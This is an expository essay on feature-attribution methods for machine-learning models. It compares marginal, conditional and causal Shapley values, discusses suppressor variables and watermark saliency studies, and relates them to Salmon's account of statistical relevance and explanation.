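Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right one in principle. Suppose several features share a common cause and all affect an outcome. If we observe that the first feature has a certain value, we also learn something about the others, so a change in the expected outcome may be partly due to them. To isolate the first feature's effect, we need to know what happens when someone sets it to that value. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, developed a notation in which $do(X_1 = x_1)$ means setting the feature and $X_1 = x_1$ means observing it.

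They then distinguish a feature of the world from the number that someone enters into the model. Air pressure moves a real barometer, but the two numbers in the computer have no such link, and we can change either one and leave the other alone. The inputs cause the output, and this is the only causal fact the argument needs. It follows that

$$E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

where Y is the model's output. The right-hand side is the marginal value function.

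Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with a conditional average and used the marginal average only to approximate it. According to Janzing and colleagues, the marginal average is the correct value function, so researchers who try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional probabilities better are making it worse.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reached a similar conclusion from an axiom they call Dummy, which requires a score of zero for any feature that the model doesn't use. In one of their examples, the model returns y² and doesn't use a second feature, x. In nearly all cases x = 1 and y is 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. In a very rare case x = y = 5, and the model returns 25. Either feature's value is enough to identify that case, so the conditional version divides the 22.5 difference from the average equally between the two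 features, giving x a score of 11.25.

This is consistent with the proof that Shapley values give zero to a player who contributes nothing, because that proof is about the value function, whereas Dummy is about the model. The value function here is a conditional expectation, and the barometer reading changes it without changing the model's output.

Sundararajan and Najmi also found the problem in real data. They trained a linear model on 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features, but the conditional version also gave scores to the other seven. They add that the scores are fragile when computed directly from the training data. A tiny amount of random noise is enough to make every value in a patient's record unique. The first feature we learn then always identifies the patient, so all ten features get the same score. Averaging over patients with similar values avoids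 this, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, which are less convincing. They fitted linear models, including some on smartphone measurements, and defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from its mean. The marginal version came much closer to this than the conditional version did. But for a linear model this product is the marginal Shapley value, so they assumed the conclusion that the experiments were meant to support. The features with a weight of zero are better evidence, because most people would agree that an unused input contributes nothing to the computation.

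Rozenfeld criticizes the conditional version more directly, arguing that it treats correlation as causation in both directions at once. With two features, the conditional scores are the average of the scores from two causal stories. On our day when both features are 1, P gets 0.5 and R gets 0 if the pressure moves the barometer, while P gets 0.1 and R gets 0.4 if the barometer moves the pressure. The averages are 0.3 for P and 0.2 for R.

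This objection works only if the scores are supposed to measure causes, as Rozenfeld thinks any explanation must. The conditional version can also measure how much information each feature gives about the output, and a barometer reading does give some information about the output of a model that takes pressure as an input. Giving the barometer a score on that basis is a fallacy only if someone also claims that its reading produced the output.

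### Inputs unlike anything in the data

Defenders of the conditional version object that the marginal version creates unrealistic inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from US census data, where combining one person's marital status with another person's other features can produce a husband who has never married. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, argues that a model's output for such combinations has little practical relevance because the training data contained nothing like them.

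Sometimes nearly all the altered inputs are impossible. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with three features, where the third is the product of the first two. To find the expected output when we know only the first two, the marginal version draws the third from other cases, so it almost never equals the product of the two known values.

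The scores can then depend on behaviour that no real case would reveal. Rozenfeld mentions people under 16 with a driving licence as an impossible combination. Suppose half the people in a data set are under 16, half of the rest have a licence, and a model returns 1 for everyone aged 16 or over and 0 for all the children in the data. For an adult with a licence, the marginal scores depend on what the model would return for a child with one:

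- if it would return 0, age scores 0.5 and the licence scores 0;
- if it would return 1, age and the licence score 0.25 each.

Training does not determine which of these models we get, and both give the same output for any real person. The example also shows that the marginal version doesn't always obey Salmon's rule. Within the data, age screens off the licence from the output, so Salmon would leave the licence out, but the marginal version gives it half the credit in the second model.

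A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and others built models that discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP creates. KernelSHAP's scores then made the models look fair.

Rozenfeld replies that extrapolation is a practical problem that better data or better models can at least partly fix, whereas the conditional version is wrong in principle. This seems right for combinations that are rare but possible, but it is harder to accept for a child with a licence, because no amount of data could show what the model ought to return. A defender of the marginal version might say that the model does respond to the licence in that case, and that the score should reflect this. But someone who asked why the model returned 1 for an adult probably wasn't asking about children with licences.

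### Proxies and duplicate features

The conditional version can be right to give credit to features the model doesn't use. In redlining, a lender refuses applicants from certain neighbourhoods, and the neighbourhood acts as a proxy for race. A model could do the same with an applicant's postcode, without taking race as an input. The marginal version would then give race a score of 0, but the conditional version could give it a substantial score, because race helps to predict the postcode and therefore the output.

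Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show this in data on 25,535 people from a US health survey. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they included body mass index among the features to be scored, the conditional scores gave it some credit, although the model had never used it. They suggest that conditional scores could help expose hidden dependence on a sensitive feature, but note that simpler tools, such as checking correlations, can do this too.

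Sundararajan and Najmi worry about the opposite error. An auditor who requires that a model not use a feature may see a large conditional score for that feature and wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Both concerns are reasonable. A conditional score can't distinguish a model that uses race from one that uses a proxy for it. Comparing it with the marginal score may help, since a high conditional score with a marginal score of 0 is a likely sign that the model uses a proxy.

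Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22". The marginal version can evaluate the model on unrealistic inputs. The conditional version requires an estimate of how the features are related, and its scores depend on which features we include, even ones the model ignores.

Their example of the second drawback involves adding an exact copy of a feature. We can see the effect by adding several barometers to the storm model. Suppose the barometers always agree with one another, their shared reading matches the pressure on 90 per cent of days, and the model still returns P.

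| Barometers in the data | Conditional score for P | All barometers together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

With nine barometers, most orders put at least one of them before the pressure, so the pressure usually adds only 0.1. It gets 28 per cent of the credit, although it is the only feature the model uses. The marginal scores stay at 0.5 for the pressure and 0 for every barometer. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could produce different figures if one included a duplicate of a sensitive feature and the other left it out.

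### "True to the model" or "true to the data"

Chen and colleagues think the better version depends on what someone wants to learn. They recommend the marginal version, which is "true to the model", for learning how a particular model behaves, and the conditional version, which is "true to the data", for learning about the world from the model. They tested each recommendation with an experiment.

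For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers on a lending website would default. They ranked each applicant's features by score, replaced up to ten of them in turn with their averages, and recorded the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much faster when they replaced features in the order of the marginal ranking. This is expected because, in a logistic regression, a feature's marginal score for the log odds is exactly how much the log odds change when we replace that feature with its average. The test also keeps the applicant's other features fixed, but in real life they may change too. For example, someone who takes a better-paid job has a higher income but also less time in the current job.

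The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response by adding up their activity and some noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did. But when they switched to an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated features, marginal scores could also spread credit among correlated genes. At least part of the advantage therefore came from spreading credit, which doesn't require conditional probabilities.

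The distinction is useful, but "true to the data" is too strong. Both value functions average the model's output and neither includes the target, so conditional scores can describe the world only as far as the model does. If a model has learned something false about storms, its conditional scores show which features go along with its mistaken predictions.

### Adding causal knowledge

Some researchers have tried to avoid the choice by using what we know about how the features affect one another. Ordinary Shapley values treat features that carry the same information equally, but Frye and colleagues think this is wrong if one of the features causes the other. Their asymmetric Shapley values use conditional probabilities but, in the main version, average only over the orders in which known causes come before their effects. This doesn't require a complete causal diagram, because features whose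 causal order we don't know can come in any order.

They tried this on a neural network that predicted from the census data whether someone earned over $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict several later features, including occupation and hours worked, and their ordinary values included much of its influence.

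Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change the value function to

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)].$$

Heskes and colleagues use the same expression as Janzing and colleagues, but they intervene on the features in the world instead of on the model's inputs. If pressure moves the barometer, setting the pressure also changes the distribution of readings, while setting the reading by hand does not change the pressure. A feature can then have a direct effect, as an input to the model, and an indirect effect, through other features that it changes. Marginal scores include only direct effects.

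Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts bike rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. They compare an autumn day and a winter day, both at 13 degrees. Marginal Shapley values explain both predictions in the same way. Causal Shapley values also attribute part of each prediction to the season, because of its usual effect on the temperature, so they reflect that 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn.

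We can compare all four versions on the storm data, where P and R agree on 90 per cent of days, P causes R, and both are 1.

| Version | Model returns P: scores for P and R | Model returns R: scores for P and R |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.3 |
| Asymmetric | 0.5 and 0 | 0.4 and 0.1 |
| Causal | 0.5 and 0 | 0.2 and 0.3 |

When the model returns P, both causal approaches agree with the marginal version and with Salmon's rule. When the model returns R, the reading screens off the pressure from the output, so Salmon's rule would leave out the pressure. Only the marginal version also leaves it out, since the two causal approaches by design credit the pressure for moving the barometer. For this model, screening off removes the more remote cause and keeps the symptom, which is the reverse of what Salmon used it for.

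If the pressure P and the reading R always agree, asymmetric Shapley values are 0.5 for P and 0 for R whichever feature the model uses, because they credit the first feature in the causal order with everything it can predict. Causal Shapley values distinguish a model that uses P from one that uses R, but computing them requires setting R without changing P, which again produces unrealistic inputs.

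Heskes and colleagues add that asymmetric values can change when we assume a causal link of zero strength. In the exclusive-or model, if we merely declare that the first feature comes before the second, the scores for a "yes" change from 0.25 each to 0 and 0.5. Kumar and colleagues consider the asymmetric approach's sensitivity to prior causal knowledge a serious limitation. Rozenfeld answers that leaving out explicit causal assumptions only makes them implicit, which is a fair point about any score we want to read causally.

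### The dispute in 2026

Researchers still disagree about which version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says the conditional version has become standard and leaves the marginal version aside. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for models built from decision trees, use the marginal version by default. The older TreeSHAP method, which follows the splits in the trees and uses the training cases that reach each branch, is closer to the conditional version. But according to Kumar and colleagues, it can't credit a feature that the trees never use, because the trees contain no information about it. Two people who say they used "SHAP" may therefore have computed different quantities.

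Much of the recent work on the conditional version is about estimating it well. One 2026 approach uses tabular foundation models, which learn from many tables in advance and can then make predictions for a new one. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* adds confidence intervals for importance over a whole population. According to the paper, existing packages don't provide these intervals with established guarantees. Better estimates address the complaints about computation and noise, but not the one about unused features, since even a perfect estimate for our first storm model would give the barometer 0.2.

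*RelShap* (2026) uses exact rules in the data, such as a postcode determining a city. If the postcode is known, the method can fill in the city too, so in a linear model half of the city's marginal score moves to the postcode. If only the city is known, the method draws the postcode from all cases. The method therefore avoids some impossible combinations but not all, since the postcode it draws may belong to a different city.

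*MinShap* (2026) is closer to Salmon's concern. Redundant features like the barometer can have positive Shapley values, so for feature selection the paper proposes replacing the average over orders with a rule aimed at redundancy. If we simply took each feature's smallest contribution, the barometer would score 0 and the pressure 0.1 in the 90 per cent example, so we would keep only the pressure. But if the two always agreed, both would score 0 and we would discard everything the model can use, even though Salmon's partition would still have its two cells.

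Researchers also use causal versions. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies asymmetric values to genetic data and states that imposing a causal order leaves marginal scores unchanged. This is true when each feature contributes separately, as in a linear model, but not in general. In the exclusive-or example, the features are independent, so the marginal and conditional scores are the same, and imposing a causal order changes both.

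Sarpong and Commey treat the two value functions as answers to different questions and ask researchers to report which one they used. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) likewise defines both. Reporting the choice is sensible and would prevent much of the confusion about unused features. Users must still decide which question matters, and both may matter in an audit for proxies.

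Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, think that data alone can't settle a feature's importance under either version, at least if we want to learn about the target. In their method, we observe the feature being scored but intervene on the features that we already know:

$$E[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)].$$

Here Y is the target, not the output. The purpose is to stop a feature from gaining importance only because we have observed one of its effects. This can happen with suppressors, which are independent of the target but help remove noise from another feature. To compute the difference, we need to know the causal structure of the data, which we cannot in general learn from the model or its training set.

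## Testing whether high scores track the target

Attribution scores describe a model's output, but people often read them as facts about the target. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016, they imagined a doctor whose model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME shows that sneezing and a headache counted towards flu and that a lack of fatigue counted against it. The doctor uses this to decide whether to trust the prediction. But the doctor can check the list against medical knowledge only if a high score means that the symptom is related to flu, not just to the model's output.

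Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, find the same assumption behind three common uses of attribution scores: checking a model or its data for faults, discovering new associations in science, and working out what to change to get a better result. They state it as a condition called the statistical association property. If $e_j$ is the score of feature $X_j$ and Y is the target, then

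$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y,$$

where the symbol on the right means "is not independent of". A feature may score only if it is associated with the target. The reverse need not hold, since a model can ignore a feature that is associated with the target.

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) proposed the condition as a minimal assumption people make when given an explanation. In Salmon's terms, a feature meets the condition if at least one of its values is statistically relevant to the target within the whole population.

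### A feature that scores without being informative

Suppressors, which help a model only by letting it remove noise, are the usual counterexample. Wilming and colleagues give a medical example. Suppose a disease raises the level of a blood marker, the marker's normal level differs between the sexes, and the disease is equally common in both. A model that takes sex as an input can subtract the normal level for that sex, which improves its diagnoses, even though a patient's sex alone gives no information about whether the patient is ill.

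Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce this to two features. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the target z and some noise n be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, so that all four combinations are equally common. The features are $x_1 = z + n$ and $x_2 = n$. The best model outputs $x_1 - x_2 = z$, which is always right.

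| z | n | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Marginal SHAP scores | Conditional SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 and −1 | 1 and 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 and −1 | −0.5 and −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 and 1 | −1 and 0 |

Both features average 0 over the population, so the average output is also 0. For the input $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = -1$, under the marginal value function, setting $x_1$ to its average value of 0 does not change the expected output, and setting $x_2$ to −1 raises the expected output by 1, whichever feature we set first. The scores are therefore 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ gets all the credit even though it is independent of the target.

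The conditional version gives $x_2$ half the credit for the same input. Learning either feature alone doesn't change the expected output, but learning both determines the output, so whichever we learn second makes the difference.

Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores as the marginal version. The gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$ at every input, so a saliency map would give the two equal importance. Looking only at the top scores doesn't help either. If the noise in $x_1$ were three times as strong, the best model would be $x_1 - 3x_2$, and for z = 1 and n = −1 the scores would be −2 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$.

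In 2023, Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for the scores that many other methods give when the noise is normally distributed. LIME, permutation importance, counterfactual explanations and both versions of SHAP gave the suppressor a nonzero score whenever its noise was correlated with the noise in the other feature. Several methods gave it a score of zero, and all of them use the relations between features in the data. One of them scores each feature by its covariance with the output, which in our example is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

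The earlier paper tested such methods on artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class affected the upper left and lower left patches, and a noise pattern affected the upper left and upper right. Most methods highlighted the upper right patch, although it had no relation to the class. Layer-wise relevance propagation and some permutation-based methods gave it much more importance than the lower left patch, which carried the class signal without that pattern.

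### Relevance within a narrower class

Learning that $x_2 = -1$ leaves the probability of z = 1 at 0.5, so the suppressor is irrelevant to the target in the population as a whole. But among cases with $x_1 = 0$, learning that $x_2 = -1$ raises that probability from 0.5 to 1, so the suppressor is maximally relevant within this narrower reference class.

Salmon's rule requires us to divide a class wherever a relevant division is available, so his explanation of z would have to include $x_2$. Dividing the cases by $x_1$ alone leaves those with $x_1 = 0$ mixed and scores 0.5 on his measure of how much a partition achieves. Dividing by both features scores 1, the maximum. The feature $x_1$ does not screen off $x_2$, because $x_2$ still makes a difference once we know $x_1$.

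A medical example from Martin and Haufe shows how strong this kind of relevance can be. A patient's blood glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate at breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, regardless of what they ate that morning. By these figures, a reading of 130 means an 87 per cent chance of diabetes after a breakfast with 40 units of carbohydrate but only about a 1 per cent chance after one with 80, so a doctor needs to know what the patient ate to interpret the reading properly.

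Martin and Haufe nevertheless call the association between breakfast and diabetes spurious, because SHAP gives a large breakfast a negative score, and someone could draw the absurd conclusion that it protects against diabetes. That conclusion doesn't follow from Salmon's model, which gives a probability of diabetes for each combination of breakfast and reading, not for breakfast alone.

The association property is therefore narrower than Salmon's model, and the exclusive-or example makes the gap as wide as possible. Each input is independent of the answer, so a method with the property must give both inputs a score of zero, although together they determine the answer completely. Martin and Haufe accept that scoring features one at a time misses information of this kind. (They illustrate it with the product of two features, which amounts to exclusive-or if the features are +1 or −1 but fails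 for the values 0 and 1 that they print.)

Photographs raise the same difficulty. An object can appear almost anywhere, so the brightness of any one pixel may be distributed in nearly the same way for every class, with the useful information lying in how pixels combine. Taken literally, the property could rule out almost any score in an attribution map for a photograph of a horse. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in their 2021 paper and leave a better definition for such cases to future work.

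### Whether scoring a suppressor is an error

The argument for calling a suppressor's high score an error is that it can mislead people. A clinician who sees a high score for sex may conclude that the disease is more common in one sex. Another clinician, who knows that it isn't, may reject a model that is working perfectly. A patient who asks what to change may be told to change a suppressor, which could alter the model's output but wouldn't affect the disease. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) treats such scores as false positives. Its example is again a model that computes $x_1 - x_2$, whose weights suggest that both features contribute equally although $x_2$ contains only noise.

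The model does depend on the suppressor, however. If we replaced $x_2$ with its average, the output would be $x_1$, which is 0 in half of all cases. Predictions in those cases would be no better than chance, and accuracy would fall from 100 to 75 per cent. A developer who removed every feature with no association to the target would therefore make the model much less accurate. Haufe and colleagues recognise that people need different information about a model. A developer may want a list of all the features it uses, a physician may want to know whether it relies on features with no biological relevance, and a regulator may want to know whether a protected attribute such as race affects decisions unduly. They argue that no current method can meet all three needs.

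A score for a suppressor thus correctly describes how the output depends on the inputs, but it is wrong if read as a statement about the target. The association property tests only whether scores are right about the target, so it is a good requirement for a method that screens for signs of a disease but a poor definition of importance in general.

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes the opposite misreading. Some measures score a feature by what it adds once all the others are known, so a feature strongly associated with the target can score zero if another feature carries the same information. Zero is the right score for someone choosing which features to keep, but it doesn't mean the feature is unrelated to the target.

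The difference matters most in audits. Suppose a hiring test measures ability but adds a few points for one group, and a model subtracts those points. This is the suppressor example with ability as z, the test score as $x_1$ and the group as $x_2$. The group may get the highest attribution score even though the output is independent of it. If an auditor had the group feature removed from the model, its output would include the test's bias. Haufe and colleagues also question whether such a model "uses" the feature, since a change in the noise itself would alter both features and leave the output the same.

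One remedy is to report, beside each score, whether the feature is associated with the target. This would separate informative features from suppressors in all the examples so far except exclusive-or. Each of its two inputs is independent of the target on its own, and the model uses both, so they would look like suppressors even though neither removes noise. To tell such inputs from suppressors, we would have to examine which other features the model combines each one with.

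### Watermarks on photographs of cats and dogs

Scores can fail to track the target in a two-feature model with a suppressor. The best-known evidence that scores track the target in practice is the high scores on the watermark in the horse photographs. The watermark was specific to one class, so the map seemed to have revealed a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. The case doesn't show what the map would have looked like if the watermark had been equally common in both classes.

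Benedict Clark and colleagues ran that comparison in *Feature salience*, published in February 2026. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the data. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared at the top of 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures, so it helped to predict the class. In the second, it appeared on half of each and had no predictive value. The third had no watermark. The team trained 25 convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on each version, using five random divisions of the data and five random starting points.

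They then tested every network on all three kinds of data. The figures below are the percentage chance that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
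| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the top row had learned the shortcut. They did best when the watermark was a clue and 13 points worse when it wasn't. Networks trained with the watermark on half of each class did about equally well on all three tests.

If attribution scores tracked the target, the watermark should score much higher in the top row than in the middle one. Clark and colleagues applied deconvolution, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, known as LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. They took the absolute value of every pixel's score and divided the average in the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. A result of 2 means that watermark pixels scored twice as high as a typical pixel. These are the results for dog pictures with two of the methods:

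| Watermarks in training | Integrated gradients, watermark present | Integrated gradients, absent | LRP-αβ, watermark present | LRP-αβ, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 1.80 | 1.11 | 1.94 | 1.00 |
| Half of each | 1.64 | 1.04 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| None | 2.31 | 1.20 | 2.87 | 1.15 |

Adding a watermark raised the scores in every row, most of all for networks trained without watermarks. Across all the networks, the watermark's presence explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in these relative scores, depending on the method. For networks trained with watermarks, whether the watermark had been a clue explained only 2 or 3 per cent. This share rises to between 8 and 31 per cent if we include the networks trained without watermarks, largely because the watermark's scores were so high for those networks.

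In the 80/20 data, four fifths of the pictures without a watermark show cats, so a missing watermark is as good a clue to "cat" as a watermark is to "dog". Yet the columns for pictures without a watermark show about the same scores for the area where the watermark would have appeared as for the rest of the picture.

An edge-detection filter, which marks abrupt changes in brightness and uses no trained model, gave a relative score of 1.58 for dog pictures with the watermark and 1.05 for those without it. Integrated gradients gave similar scores on the networks trained with an even split. The attribution maps also looked much like the filter's output.

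A second study used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of whole pictures. When half the animal pictures were darker and half the vehicle pictures lighter, the networks learned a much stronger shortcut, and their performance fell from 96.8 to 64.3 once lightness was no longer a clue. For four of the five methods, however, the share of the score given to lightness depended mostly on the test picture's brightness, whatever the network had learned. Only deconvolution behaved as a method that tracked the target should, giving lightness a higher share in altered pictures only when lightness had been a clue in training.

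Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect salience, meaning how bright or sharply contrasting a part of the test picture is, and depend little on what the network learned. They don't rule out some influence from informativeness and novelty.

### Other explanations of the watermark scores

The experiment is strong evidence against treating a high score as a sign of association with the target. It is weaker evidence that the scores do not depend on the model, because a salient watermark may also affect the model's output.

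The clearest case is the networks trained without watermarks, whose performance fell from 89.8 to 87.1 when half the pictures had a watermark. The watermark must therefore have changed some outputs. Performance fell further, to 84.7, when most of the marked pictures showed dogs. This suggests that the unfamiliar watermark tended to push the output towards "cat", which would lower performance most when the marked pictures were mainly of dogs. The watermark's scores were also highest for these networks, and those scores could be right as statements about the output.

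The scores from networks trained with an even split are harder to explain this way, because the watermark barely affected those networks' performance. But the networks may have treated it as a suppressor, using its pixels to recover the fur underneath. Clark and colleagues considered this but rejected it as the main explanation, because networks that had never had a chance to learn this correction gave even higher scores. That is a fair objection to a single explanation for all three rows, but the scores could be high for different reasons in different networks.

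Taking absolute values may also hide a real difference. In the suppressor example, the marginal scores at $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$ are 2 and −1. They add up to 1, because the noise raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, but their absolute values add up to 3. Similarly, a network that corrects for the watermark could have large positive and negative scores that cancel, while a network that relies on it could have scores that mostly share the same sign. Taking absolute values would make the two look alike. A better test of how the scores relate to the output would be to add up the signed scores in the watermarked area and compare the total with how much the output changes when someone adds the watermark.

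The choice of baseline probably accounts for part of the brightness effect. The experiment used default settings. With a black baseline, integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average slope by its brightness. A pixel with a brightness of 0.2 can rise to 0.8 under the watermark, which would quadruple its score if the slope stayed the same. Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed just as well, but the same pixel now went from 0.8 to 0.2, which would cut its score to a quarter. The watermark's relative score fell for GradientSHAP and LRP-ε, and for integrated gradients on the networks trained with watermarks.

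For these methods, the reversal more likely comes from comparing every picture with the value 0 than from a tendency to give high scores to whatever a person would notice. That comparison doesn't explain the results for deconvolution or LRP-αβ, which scored the watermark highly under both encodings. Edges are a more likely cause of those scores, either because the two methods pick up edges regardless of the output or because the networks respond to them.

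The 2 or 3 per cent difference also depends on the experiment's design. The watermark was a clue in four out of five pictures, and the networks could still recognise most animals without it. A stronger shortcut, such as a watermark on every dog and no cat, might have produced a larger difference. The lightness study partly addresses this concern, since its shortcut was much stronger and most methods' scores still followed brightness.

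None of these explanations restores the usual reading of the horse photograph. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP-αβ with the same settings as the new experiment, where the method scored the watermark somewhat higher when it was a clue (1.94) than when it wasn't (1.62). But the watermark would stand out on the map in either case, and someone with a single map has nothing to compare it with. By the measure that Boge and Mosig use for tests of a hypothesis, the highlighted watermark is weak evidence of a shortcut, because it is nearly as likely without one. Better evidence comes from counting how often the watermark appears in each class and checking whether adding or removing it changes the output.

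### Randomised networks and the dead salmon

Researchers had already found that attribution maps could look like the output of an edge detector. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and computed the maps again. For some methods, the new maps resembled the old ones. Often both mainly traced the edges in the picture. If a map stays the same after a network loses everything it learned, the map cannot show what the network had learned.

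Their procedure became a common check, known as the model parameter randomisation test. Later work extended the idea beyond attribution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects results in which several other techniques, including some that look for meaningful features inside a network or for the circuits behind a behaviour, gave plausible answers about networks with random weights.

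A method can fail the test even when its scores are accurate, because a random network still has an output that scores can describe correctly. If random weights give the model in our two-feature example the form $0.3x_1 + 0.8x_2$, the marginal scores at $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = -1$ are 0 and −0.8, which are accurate for that model. Similarly, if a random image network responds to edges, a map full of edges may be accurate. A method can also pass the test and still mislead people about the target. For example, SHAP scores change when the weights do, but they still give credit to suppressors.

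*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond. The scan covered so many small regions that some passed the test by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for this. With 10,000 regions and a 5 per cent threshold, for example, we would expect about 500 false positives.

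The paper reproduces the mistake using BERT, a language model, with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's internal values correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on those values did better than chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons should remove the weak correlations. But the classifier's success is harder to dismiss, because even a random network passes on some information about the words in its input.

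*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against a stated alternative. The simplest alternative is the same network with random weights, analysed by the same method. A finding counts only if the effect is clearly larger in the trained network than in random ones. When the paper applied such a test to classifiers trained on internal values, some apparent discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects were much smaller. It calls the comparison with random weights a "low bar" and suggests more specific alternatives, such as resetting one part of the network or using a partly trained version. It also distinguishes chance findings from mismatches between what someone measures and what they claim. Reading a score for the output as a fact about the target is such a mismatch, and correcting for chance does not fix it.

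The right alternative depends on the claim. A random network can help show whether a map reflects anything learned, but it also lacks everything else the trained network learned about cats and dogs. Testing whether a high score reveals a shortcut requires a network trained the same way, except that the watermark didn't predict the class. The networks trained with an even split meet this requirement. On marked dog pictures, integrated gradients gave the watermark a relative score of 1.80 for the networks with the shortcut and 1.64 for the even-split networks. Only the difference of 0.16 could be evidence of a shortcut, and it is less than a quarter of the 0.69 by which adding the watermark raised the score.

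## From relevance to causal mechanism

If a method gave high scores only to features associated with the target, the scores would indicate statistical relevance, which Salmon counted as explanatory in his 1970 essay. By 1984 he had decided that relevance was not enough, and that an explanation must describe the causes behind it. For a model, we can look for those causes in the world, where something makes the features and the target go together, or in the model itself, where a series of steps turns the input into the output.

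### Why Salmon gave up on relevance alone

The doubts were already there in the first essay. On a sunny day, the height of a flagpole and the position of the sun explain the length of its shadow. We can also calculate the height from the shadow, but nobody thinks that the shadow explains the height. Salmon wanted screening off to account for this asymmetry, so he treated the flagpole as two parts that workers bring together, and argued that their work screens off the shadow. But under ordinary observation, even if we know that the workers went about their job, seeing a full shadow makes it more likely that both parts are in place. The argument works only if someone can tamper with the shadow, for example by lighting the ground with mirrors, and find the flagpole still standing.

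Salmon had also appealed to experiment in the case of the cancelled performance, where he wrote that "experiment must be admitted". In both cases the experiment establishes the causal direction, which the probabilities then reflect. He said he was not at all confident that screening off could give a complete account of the relevance relations he was looking for.

In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon recalls promising a 1973 conference a paper on theoretical explanation, which explains what we observe by appeal to things we can't observe. He found that he had written about causal explanation instead. He developed the idea in a 1978 address and then his 1984 book, and came to think that explanations reveal the mechanisms that produce the facts. By then, as Hitchcock puts it, he regarded explanatory relevance as an irreducibly causal concept.

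Salmon kept part of the earlier theory. According to Woodward, in *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, Salmon's 1984 book describes explanation as a "two-stage affair". We first collect the relevance relations, still in the form of a partition into homogeneous cells, and then give a causal account of why they hold. The relevance relations are evidence for the causal account, which alone is explanatory.

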